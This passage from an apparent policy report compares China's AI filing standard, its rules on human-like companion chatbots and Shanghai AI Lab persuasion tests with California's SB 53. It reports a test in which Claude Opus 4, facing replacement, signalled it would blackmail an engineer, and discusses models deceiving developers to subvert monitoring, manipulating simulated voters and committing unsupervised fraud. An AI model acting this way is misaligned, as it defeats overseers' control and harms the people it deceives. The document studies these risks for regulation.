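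The regulator's first draft of that rule, released in April 2023, was stricter than the final version. Article 6 of the draft, in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), required a security assessment before any generative AI product served the public. It referred to the 2018 provisions, which cover only services that meet the test, so the drafters were in effect assuming that every public chatbot met it. The final measures, issued that July, moved the duty to Article 17 and limited it to services that meet the test, a change the Library of Congress (2023) also noted. The draft also covered research and development, but Article 2 of the final text, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), exempts organizations that develop or use generative AI without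 offering it to the public in mainland China.

### How officials apply the test

The final text was considerably narrower on paper, but this mattered much less in practice because officials read the public-opinion and social-mobilization test so broadly that few public services fall outside it.

None of the AI rules defines the phrase. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a client note on filing and assessment from the law firm Han Kun, applied the 2018 definition and advised reading it broadly. In their experience, a service might meet the test if its direct or indirect audience was fairly open, or if users could comment, post or leave messages. A tool sold to a business could count if the business used it to serve the public, and so could a trial version with enough testers. Zhong Lun found that in practice the 2018 test covered virtually every product through which users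 exchange information.

The authorities' first list of deep-synthesis algorithms, published in June 2023, supports these lawyers' view. It had 41 entries, and Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023) reported that one was the customer-service algorithm of Meituan, a delivery company. A bot that handles refunds seems unlikely to start a protest, so it was presumably listed because it generates text for the public.

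The test therefore measures a service's function and reach. A publicly offered model that could change most readers' opinions goes through the same procedure as a much weaker chatbot in a popular app. Under the 2018 provisions, a large increase in users may require a company to repeat its assessment even if the technology hasn't changed.

Article 23 of the 2022 rules comes closest to a measure of influence. It requires officials to grade recommendation services by several criteria, including their public-opinion attributes, their number of users and "the degree of interference in users' activities". The last criterion could in principle cover persuasive power, but the article gives no way to measure interference.

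### What filing involves

Chinese companies face two filings. Bit Wise found that the algorithm filing created in 2022 is largely a formality, but that public-facing generative AI usually has to go through a second, much harder one, which the industry calls "large model filing". The regulator introduced this second procedure before any published rule described it.

A guide for companies by the city government, the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps:

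1. The company reports to the provincial cyberspace office and receives the filing form.
2. It assesses its own model and prepares the documents, which include a security assessment report, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It gives the office test accounts, some with its content filter switched on and some without.
4. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model, repeatedly if necessary.
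5. The national regulator repeats the review and the testing, then issues a filing number or sends the company back to start again.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many firms now merely register their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they felt satisfied with a model's safety. The Guangzhou steps fit Sheehan's account better, because a company needs the number to launch and officials decide when it gets one. One of the lawyers cited in Bit Wise said it isn't really possible to fail, because the company can always adjust the model and try again, though repeated attempts still delay a start-up's launch.

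Zhang's description does fit a lighter procedure called registration (登记), for apps that call a model someone else has already filed. Local offices handle registration, and the Guangzhou guide does not require a security assessment report from these companies.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and another 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration's latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services had grown by about two-thirds in ten months, from 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Only a small minority of the filed services can be running on their own frontier models.

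### The national standard

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets most of what a company has to show in its assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full translation. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but its introduction gives filing, registration and testing as its purposes, and a company that ignored it would have trouble getting a filing or registration number. An earlier technical document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, had already required providers to assess themselves and submit the report when they filed. Some of the companies assessed under the 2025 standard helped draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

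The standard starts from a list of 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates "socialist core values", has eight items:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
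- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- any other content that laws and regulations prohibit

Nine more items concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy and reputation. The last two items apply to sensitive uses like medical advice, where the risks are useless answers and answers that grossly contradict science or "mainstream perception". No item concerns a model's skill at persuading people, and none names biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

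The company applies the list first to its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a data vendor, it takes a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which means nearly everything on the list, the company may not collect from that source. It samples again after collection and drops any source that is over the limit. It then filters the remaining data with keywords, classification software and manual checks. The standard suggests verifying the result by hand on at least 4,000 items of each type of data, of which 96 percent must be clean, and by software on at least a tenth of all the data, of which 98 percent must be clean. This screening removes much open criticism of the Party before training begins, so it can affect the model's answers on subjects that no keyword list would catch.

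CSET's translators question how fully officials can enforce the standard's more stringent parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers. They single out the provisions on personal data and copyright, which are more detailed than in earlier drafts. The filing has included the political items from the start, and companies are probably least likely to neglect them.

After training, the company tests the model's answers. The standard's reference methods call for a keyword library and three banks of test questions.

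| Tool | Minimum size | What it must cover | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library, updated weekly | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each "core values" item, 100 for each kind of discrimination | None |
| Bank of questions that may draw out unsafe answers, updated monthly | 2,000 questions | All 31 risks: 50 questions for each "core values" and discrimination item, 20 for each of the rest | At least 90 percent of answers free of all 31 risks, in 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 checked by software |
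| Bank of questions the model must refuse, updated monthly | 500 questions | 20 for each "core values" and discrimination item | At least 95 percent refused, in a sample of 300 |
| Bank of questions the model may not refuse, updated monthly | 500 questions | 20 for each of 13 topics, including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" | At most 5 percent refused, in a sample of 300 |

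The 90 percent floor applies to the model's raw output, before any outside filter removes bad answers, so Guangzhou asks for accounts with and without the filter. The company must also write its own criteria for deciding whether an answer contains one of the risks, but officials then run their own tests.

After launch, the company must screen what users type, suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal content, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and reassess the model after each important update. If the model runs on a user's phone, the company must install a keyword filter on the device and keep logs that it can retrieve.

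### A question to refuse and a question to answer

The standard sets topics for the question banks but gives no sample questions, so the example here is invented to fit its categories. Suppose a user types, "Write a leaflet calling on the workers of my city to rise up and overthrow the Communist Party." This belongs in the bank of questions to refuse, under the item on subverting state power. If the company's testers draw 300 questions from that bank, the model must refuse at least 285. The testers record only whether the model refused, so a persuasive leaflet and an unpersuasive one count equally as failures.

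Suppose the user asks, "How does China choose its president?" The question concerns China's political system and is neither extreme nor an obvious attempt to draw out illegal content, so the model has to answer it. A model that refuses more than 15 of the 300 questions in this bank fails. A company therefore can't pass by training its chatbot to change the subject whenever politics comes up.

The model's answer also has to be free of the 31 risks. It could safely say that the National People's Congress elects the president. Adding that delegates vote on a single candidate whom the Party leadership has already chosen would make the answer more informative but riskier for the company, since a cautious assessor might mark it as harming the national image. The easiest way to satisfy both this rule and the limit on refusals is to give the official account. So the limit on refusals, which appears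 to protect curious users, also gives companies a reason to train their models to recite approved answers.

### What the rules protect

The standard and the laws behind it focus on the Party's political authority, social stability, and the legal limits on what anyone may publish. The "core values" items alone require at least 1,600 keywords, while the 14 commercial, personal and special-use items require none. The stated purposes of the 2018 provisions are national security, social order and the public interest. The rules also protect individuals, for example against discrimination and invasions of privacy, but testing focuses more on the state's concerns.

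Article 9 of the 2023 measures makes the provider legally responsible as the producer of the content, which explains much of the approach. Under that rule, a chatbot's reply is more like a newspaper article than a private conversation, and the company must answer for all of it as a publisher would.

Officials present the rules in more general terms. In *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, a question-and-answer text on the 2023 measures posted by the Fushun Public Security Bureau, they cite Xi Jinping's instruction to encourage the development of general-purpose AI while guarding against its risks. They name false information, violations of personal data rights, weak data security and bias as the problems to solve, and promise an "inclusive and prudent" approach. CSIS's *规范算法推荐 发展科技法理*, a Chinese commentary on the 2022 algorithm rules, likewise presents them as a response to widespread public concern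 and as the world's first law of their kind.

In *生成式人工智能虚假信息的舆论生态挑战与治理进路*, published in Shandong University's journal, Zhang Wenxiang (2025) argues that AI disinformation breaks up the shared picture of the facts on which public opinion rests. In Zhang's account, messages tailored to people's emotions surround them with a false climate of opinion, and fabricated images set off public outrage and misdirect it. Zhang describes the channels of public opinion as "weaponized" and warns that private companies, which follow the logic of capital and technology, could hold public authority hostage. The article proposes involving many parties in governance, to break an impasse it blames on top-down dominance, and restructuring public opinion to suit generative AI.

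A 2026 article in the trade publication *Digital Economy* (数字经济) describes the danger as a threat to "public-opinion security" (舆论安全). It describes rumour-mongers who poison training data so that a model repeats their falsehoods and later models learn from its output. It also warns of opinion manipulation, a new kind of paid commenter and "ideological infiltration", a phrase Chinese officials usually apply to foreign, especially Western, influence. Security writers use a harsher term for the same fear, "cognitive warfare" (认知战), meaning an adversary's attempt to shape how a population thinks. In this view, a foreign chatbot that answers freely about Taiwan or Xinjiang is a channel for a hostile state even if nobody designed it as one, and a domestic chatbot trained on foreign data may carry some of the same influence.

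Europeans should find much of this familiar. The first draft of the EU's Code also raised concerns about large-scale disinformation and loss of trust in the media, and Zhang's point about private power applies to any country where a few companies supply the answers. The argument is weaker as a defence of China's existing rules. Covert foreign influence would justify exposing covert campaigns, but not forbidding a model to report true things that embarrass the government. The standard makes no exception for true answers that harm the national image.

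### The free-expression critique

Critics' main objection predates generative AI. When the 2018 provisions appeared, the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media policy, argued that the "security risks" they referred to came from the online population itself. It read the rules as an attempt to make the internet politically safer for the government and the Party, not safer for users. It traced them to the fear that new communication technologies might overwhelm the government and end its control of public opinion.

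DigiChina's foreword to its 2018 translation was more restrained, pointing out that the provisions put no new restrictions on what individuals could post, only heavier duties of self-inspection on companies. That is true of the text, but the companies had to identify their users, log their activity and have arrangements for giving the police technical help. People who know this are likely to be more careful about what they post, even without new rules against it.

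The objection changes with chatbots because the machine produces the words. The freedom most clearly at stake is the user's freedom to receive information. Someone who asks a factual question and gets an approved half-answer has lost that freedom, possibly without knowing it. The standard requires providers to disclose their services' limitations and a summary of the models and algorithms behind them, but it doesn't require them to publish the blocked keywords. Chinese law requires every public chatbot to favour one party's values, much as hidden instructions made the chatbot in Section 1 favour one party. Users can read that law, but they can't tell which answers it has changed, or how.

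Defenders can reply that every country restricts some speech, and that the refusal limit shows officials do want useful answers. They can also point out that many of the items on terrorism, ethnic hatred and discrimination would be uncontroversial in Europe. But "harming the national image" and "undermining social stability" are too vague for a company to know what is banned, and the company faces the consequences if it guesses wrong. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 but has never ratified, allows states to restrict expression for national security or public order only as far as necessary.

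### Catastrophic risk or content control?

China arguably treats AI influence on public opinion as a catastrophic risk, even though its rules do not use the term. Officials can keep a service offline until it satisfies them, a power California's regulators lack under SB 53. Bit Wise assessed enforcement as somewhat stricter for generative AI than for recommendation algorithms, which suggests that the government considers generative AI the greater threat. The first items on the risk list concern the survival of the political system, and a ruling party would rank a threat to that among the most catastrophic risks.

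The method of assessment doesn't fit this reading, though. Assessors of catastrophic risk try to find out the worst a model could do and how likely that is, but the Chinese standard measures the share of a model's answers that break content rules. A model can pass with 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, and an answer that incites rebellion counts the same as one that insults the elderly. Filters outside the model should catch many of the failures before users see them. Still, a 90 percent pass mark would be unacceptable for instructions on making a nerve agent, and it makes sense only if each bad answer does limited damage, which is how platforms think about moderating posts.

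The scope of the rules also fits content control better than it fits a concern about extreme persuasive ability. A regulator with that concern would start with the most capable models, wherever their developers used them. The Chinese test covers refund bots but not a powerful model that a company keeps in its laboratory or offers only abroad. It also would not reach a state agency that privately used a model to run an influence operation against another country.

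China's leaders may well believe that losing control of public opinion would be a disaster. They have responded by extending their existing controls on websites and apps to frontier models that reach the public. A model that was extremely good at persuading people of approved positions would pass every test in the standard, and the filing process would give officials no reason to notice how persuasive it was. Newer measures address influence more directly, such as the 2026 rules on human-like chatbots, which *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) lists among the latest additions to the system. So do Chinese research frameworks that treat persuasion as a model capability.

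## China's rules for human-like chatbots and its research frameworks on persuasion

A companion chatbot that never mentions politics could pass every test in China's filing standard and still harm a lonely man by flattering him until he stops seeing his friends. On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for such services. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, called them a significant expansion of China's AI governance, which had at first focused on how AI would affect existing controls on online content. On 10 April 2026 five government bodies issued the final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July.

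### What the measures forbid

The measures apply to AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style and offer "sustained emotional interaction" to the public in mainland China. Tools for customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. The draft lacked the word "sustained" and the exemptions, so it could have covered almost any friendly chatbot.

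Two of the prohibitions in Article 8 deal with influence, according to a full translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. Providers may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate interests. Article 10 also bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or get them addicted.

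Lawyers at Han Kun read the measures as aimed at algorithms that simulate feelings to manipulate people, rather than at human-like characters as such. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that the ban on manipulating users' decisions could apply to a chatbot that pushes its user to buy or invest. They explain the ban on dependence by the concern that a machine's endless patience may change what people expect of one another and weaken their social skills. They also argue that a text or voice chatbot can evoke stronger feelings than a robot, because a visible body leaves less to the imagination.

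The ban on manipulation covers users' decisions but not their beliefs. If a companion chatbot gradually changed a user's opinion of a foreign country, it would not break this rule unless the user made a decision that harmed the user's interests. The draft was broader because it did not require such harm, and it named algorithmic manipulation, misleading information and "emotional traps" as methods.

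The final text is stricter than the draft on political content, adding bans on incitement to subvert state power, violations of socialist core values and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that challenge its official history. Human-like chatbots must therefore meet the older content rules as well as the new ones on emotional influence.

### Reminders, interventions and user numbers

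The provider must tell users that they are talking to an AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat this conspicuously, for example in a pop-up window. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user to watch the time. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to obstruct the exit, so a companion chatbot could not respond with pleas to stay.

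If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly faces serious financial loss, or is in a life-threatening state such as attempting suicide, the provider must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must therefore ask users for these contacts in advance.

To notice dependence, as these duties require, a company has to monitor its users' moods and habits closely, and the same information shows which users would be easiest to manipulate. The measures limit this danger somewhat by requiring privacy protection and separate consent for training on sensitive conversation data. The draft's consent rule had covered all conversation data.

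Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office in any of these situations:

- it launches a human-like service or adds such functions to an existing one
- new technology changes the service significantly
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- the service may pose a risk to national security or the public interest
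- the authorities specify another reason or order an assessment

Launching a service triggers an assessment, so small companies are not exempt. User numbers seem to matter mainly for reassessing a service once it has grown. Providers must also file their algorithms under the 2022 rules, and app stores must check the paperwork before they list an app.

The assessment covers safety measures, training data, crisis handling, complaints, and the number of users, their ages and the time they spend on the service. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) points out that emotional dependence has no category of its own and shows up only indirectly, for instance in the data on time spent. The assessment also doesn't require an experiment on whether the chatbot changes what people believe or decide. Officials may therefore learn little about how a service affects its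 users.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with exemptions for tools such as work assistants |
| Monitoring users | Assess emotions and degree of dependence | Identify safety risks promptly |
| Suicide threats | A human takes over the conversation and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider steps in and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
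| Pop-ups saying the content is AI-generated | At first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence | On signs of dependence |
| Two hours of use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time, every two hours |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other human-like services under 14 |
| Older users | No simulation of their relatives | Ban removed; guidance and risk warnings required |
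| User numbers that trigger assessment | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active | Unchanged |
| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

Most of the changes made the rules easier for companies to follow. The draft's human takeover requirement was probably its most expensive, because a large service would have needed trained staff at all hours. Protections for minors and penalties became stricter, but the fines are still small. The highest fine, about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. An order to stop the service would cost a large company far more.

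The biggest companies responded to the rules before anyone fined them. ByteDance's Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Alibaba's Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security. Both announced that they would remove the custom characters users had built, and Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on 30 June. Quartz (2026) reported that the new rules were forcing ByteDance and Alibaba to wind down these tools. Some users had about ten days' notice before they lost characters modelled on dead relatives. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its companion app, and smaller apps kept running. If users move to those apps, the measures may have shifted emotional dependence to companies that officials watch less closely.

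The companies had to guess what "sustained emotional interaction" means, and they removed the features meant purely for companionship. It is harder to decide whether the term covers a writing assistant that someone confides in every night. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticize the measures for imprecise definitions, for leaving the position of the regulated companies unclear and for using a single standard to identify vulnerable people. They want the law to consider a user's mental condition and to separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. Considering mental condition seems more urgent, because a depressed adult may be more at risk from an affectionate chatbot than a mentally healthy pensioner is.

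### Influence in ethics review and the governance framework

The ethics review rules that ten government departments published in April 2026 come closer to treating influence as a property of the technology. Duan and colleagues explain that companies must first review certain AI projects themselves, and then the authorities arrange a second review by experts. These projects include human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour or emotions. They also include models and applications able to mobilize public opinion or "guide social consciousness" (社会意识引导能力), such as large-scale virtual presenters and AI opinion leaders, the examples Duan and colleagues give.

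This review covers research and development, which the 2023 measures on generative AI exempt if the result is not offered to the public. A laboratory could therefore need approval for a persuasive model before it has any users. However, projects can skip the expert review if they already go through a filing or approval process that requires them to meet ethics conditions. The list sets no measurable threshold for influence, so a company would have to judge whether its model belongs on it.

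China's AI Safety Governance Framework, drafted by the standards committee TC260, is broader and has no legal force. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0, from September 2024, as a governance "toolbox". Version 2.0, from September 2025, warns that people can use AI to spread false content and steer public opinion, including in cognitive warfare. It also warns that personalised services may narrow what users see and that human-like chatbots may make users emotionally dependent. The regulator addressed emotional dependence in its draft rules three months later. TC260 has since moved on to version 3.0, which the newsletter AI Safety in China covered in September 2026.

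### The Shanghai framework and its tests

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, treats persuasion as a capability that a laboratory can test. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the voluntary framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary international safety pledges from 2024, had fulfilled them, so there is little reason to expect this framework to have much effect.

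The laboratory published its first test results the same month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025), which lists "persuasion and manipulation" as one of seven risk areas, alongside cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. It describes the risk as a model causing significant shifts in the opinions of people or other models through dialogue, "especially" by non-transparent or unfair influence. As in the EU's entry, hidden influence makes the risk worse, but influence doesn't have to be hidden to count.

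The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, a company can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a "red line", the company must not develop or deploy it further until it has reduced the risk. The red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and the yellow lines are scenarios that could lead to them, defined by who might cause the harm, where the model is in use and what it can do. A test score alone therefore isn't enough to determine a model's zone.

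Most of the models fell in the yellow zone for persuasion because they influenced people effectively, and none crossed the red line. By the laboratory's own standard, most leading models of mid-2025 therefore already needed tighter controls, but their developers had no duty to apply them.

This result came from conversations with people about nine controversial topics, in settings such as political debates. The researchers measured how far participants' opinions moved in a direction chosen in advance and how often the model succeeded. More capable models were more persuasive, especially those that reason at length before answering. Weaker models more often hardened participants' original views.

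The newer tests replaced the human participants with models. In version 1.5 of the same report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on ten recent models. In one, each model tried to reverse the attitude of a simulated voter played by one fixed model. In the other, each model tried to manipulate how another model voted.

| Persuading model | Shifted the simulated voter's attitude | Manipulated the vote |
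|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 82.6% | 65.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 (ByteDance) | 82.2% | 94.4% |

The figures for attitudes look more alarming than they should because any movement in the intended direction counted as a success. The average shift separated the models more clearly, from 2.69 for GPT-5.2 to 5.21 for Gemini-3-Pro on the test's scale. GPT-5.2 may have scored low because it is less persuasive or because it was less likely to try to manipulate a voter. The EU's Code tries to avoid this ambiguity by giving testers access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

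Liu and colleagues attribute the high success rates partly to the target models' training, which taught them to please. People don't have this training, so it is risky to apply the results to them. The test is still useful for judging AI agents that negotiate or make decisions for someone, since another AI could talk them into a bad decision.

To address the same weakness, the researchers trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 on 9,566 records of human behaviour, with added reasoning about how people resist persuasion, and then rewarded the models for holding their position. They report that this reduced the average opinion shift by 62 percent in the smaller version and 49 percent in the larger, though the individual scores for the smaller one imply a reduction closer to 60 percent. The training makes a model harder to persuade but does not protect people from a persuasive model.

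The tests are also relevant to the European dispute over whether manipulation is "specific" to the most advanced models. The conversations with people suggest that capability matters. But in the voting test, Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did much better than GPT-5.2. This partly supports the view that a compute threshold would miss some of the most manipulative models, though the human results deserve more weight because they measured effects on people.

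### Closer to the EU, with differences

On balance, these newer Chinese rules and frameworks are closer to the EU's entry on harmful manipulation than to China's own filing rules. They cover a chatbot's effects on its users, whereas the filing rules mainly cover whether its answers are acceptable.

The binding Chinese measures are most like the AI Act's Article 5 ban on manipulative systems, since both apply to finished services and concern harm to the people affected. The Code's entry is broader than either. If someone used an ordinary work assistant to mislead a minister, the Chinese measures would probably not apply, because the case would not involve sustained emotional interaction.

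The Code's entry probably leaves out influence that nobody planned, but China's ban on excessive pandering could cover a chatbot that flatters users into dependence by accident, depending on how officials interpret "induce".

The Shanghai framework is the closest match to the Code, since it lists persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons and specifies when companies should stop. But a signatory of the Code must send its assessment of manipulation to the AI Office, while no Chinese company has to run the Shanghai tests or show the results to a regulator. The framework also measures shifts in opinion without separating honest persuasion from distortion, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a conspiracy theory could score as dangerous.

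The greatest difference concerns manipulation that serves the state. The Code's entry makes no exception for a government that distorts its own citizens' beliefs. China's measures require companion chatbots and their training data to conform to socialist core values. A chatbot that used a lonely user's affection to persuade him of the official position on Taiwan would probably not break any rule, unless it also led him to make a decision that harmed his own interests.

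## California's SB 53 and the harms its definition leaves out

SB 53 has no counterpart to China's ban on emotional manipulation or to the EU's entry on harmful manipulation. Its main duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk" that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added to the state's Business and Professions Code in section 22757.11(c). A harm counts only if it meets every part of that definition. Some kinds of deception meet it, but deceiving voters does not.

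### The definition, part by part

The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The model doesn't have to be the only cause. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

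- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The list is closed because it has no final item for other harms of similar gravity. Courts must construe the act "liberally", which might help with an ambiguous word but could hardly add a fourth item.

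### Why a swayed election doesn't count

Suppose a political consultant pays for access to a frontier model and has it talk privately with three million undecided voters over six weeks. The model poses as a neighbour and tells each voter the lie most likely to persuade them. The consultant's candidate wins a close race he would otherwise have lost.

Nobody has died or lost property. Even if the surprise result reduced the value of shares by $50 billion, the loss would not count, because section 22757.16 excludes falls in the value of equity.

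The campaign is also hard to describe as a single incident, since it consists of millions of separate conversations. The act doesn't define "incident", so a lawyer could argue that one campaign is one incident. But an earlier draft covered any "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the legislature removed the last two terms, which weakens that argument.

Finally, the model has not done anything on the list. Lying to voters is not murder, assault, extortion or theft, and the consultant was supervising the work. The model did not evade the consultant's control, since it did what the consultant wanted. Even if the consultant got around the developer's safeguards, the model itself would not have evaded the developer's control.

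If the consultant had the model spread a false story about a religious minority and 60 people died in the riot that followed, the campaign would meet the casualty threshold and probably the single-incident requirement. It would still fall outside the definition because a human directed the model, so its conduct would not be on the list. Persuasion does count as a means of harm if the model has escaped control. A model that evaded its developer and then persuaded people to do something that killed more than 50 of them would meet the definition, whether or not the persuasion was a crime.

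The definition also limits other parts of the act. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company would not break that rule by publicly denying that its model could sway voters, even if it knew the model could. The act protects safety staff who report a substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", so an employee who reported a model's effect on voters would have to rely on other laws for protection. The act's ban on local rules also covers only catastrophic risk, which arguably leaves cities free to regulate manipulation by frontier models.

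### The deception that does count

"Theft by false pretense" means getting someone to hand over property by lying to them. Suppose an AI agent, running unsupervised, phones the finance departments of several hundred companies in one afternoon, imitates their chief executives' voices and talks the staff into transferring $1.2 billion. This probably meets the definition. The act defines property as "tangible or intangible", so cryptocurrency counts as well as gold.

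The agent needs much the same skills as the consultant's model, since both impersonate someone, adjust the lie to the listener and answer objections. SB 53 counts the use of these skills to take enough money from people, but not to deprive them of their votes.

However, the conditions on fraud are strict. If a criminal gang supervised the phone calls, the same theft would fall outside the definition. Supervised fraud seems more likely than fraud an AI runs alone. If the calls took place over a year, the developer could argue that they were several hundred small incidents rather than one.

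Extortion under California's Penal Code includes using threats to obtain an official act from a public officer. An unsupervised model that blackmailed an official into switching off a flood-warning system could therefore meet SB 53's definition if more than 50 people drowned. The part of the EU's entry that concerns "high-stakes decision-makers" is similar, but it also covers deceiving an official and doesn't require any deaths.

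In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the September 2025 hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Researchers let the model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model signalled that it would blackmail the engineer.

The act's incident rules cover another kind of deception, by a model against its own developer. Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state, and one of the four kinds is a model using "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count, and the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the only one of the four kinds that doesn't require harm to have already happened.

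SB 53 might require a developer to report a model that lies to its engineers about disabling a log, even if the lie hurts nobody, but it does not require a report when a model lies to millions of voters. It makes sense to treat lying to engineers as urgent, because a developer that can't trust its own monitoring can't judge the model's other dangers either, but that doesn't explain why lying to voters requires no report.

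### No exclusion for speech

SB 53 has no express exemption for speech, opinion or political content. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and information already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

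SB 53's exclusion for public information comes closest to protecting speech, but it covers only information already available elsewhere. A chatbot that repeats a textbook passage about a pathogen adds little to the danger, so the developer doesn't have to treat the passage as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion would give little help to a consultant who uses a chatbot to lie to voters, because a lie composed for one voter during a conversation isn't available anywhere else.

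SB 53 leaves out election manipulation because the list doesn't include it. If the legislature added it, most of it would be covered despite the three exclusions. The court cases over California's election-deepfake laws offer some evidence about whether the drafters had the First Amendment in mind when they wrote the list.

### From SB 1047 to a closed list

Senator Wiener's previous bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), did have an open-ended item. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, and "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. The Senate Judiciary Committee described an early version whose list of hazardous capabilities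 also ended with an open-ended item, "other comparably severe threats".

An ambitious attorney general might have used this item against a model that swung an election. The argument would have been difficult, since courts usually interpret such a phrase in light of the items before it, which all involve mass casualties or heavy financial damage. But some people worried about how broadly the phrase could be read. In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that courts could easily interpret it to cover scenarios its defenders considered far-fetched.

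Legislators had read about manipulation before they voted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from that June, opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies listed "manipulation and misinformation" among the serious risks, along with deeper inequality and the loss of control of AI systems. In summing up what the bill would achieve, the staff quoted only the letter's words about loss of control.

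Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his message, which the Assembly's later analyses reprint, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He did not criticize the list of harms. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and asked a group of experts to advise him.

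Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. By March the bill protected whistleblowers who reported a "critical risk", and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) shows that the definition of that term no longer included the open-ended item. The table tracks the definition from that version onward.

| Version | Size of harm | Crimes by the model that count | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|
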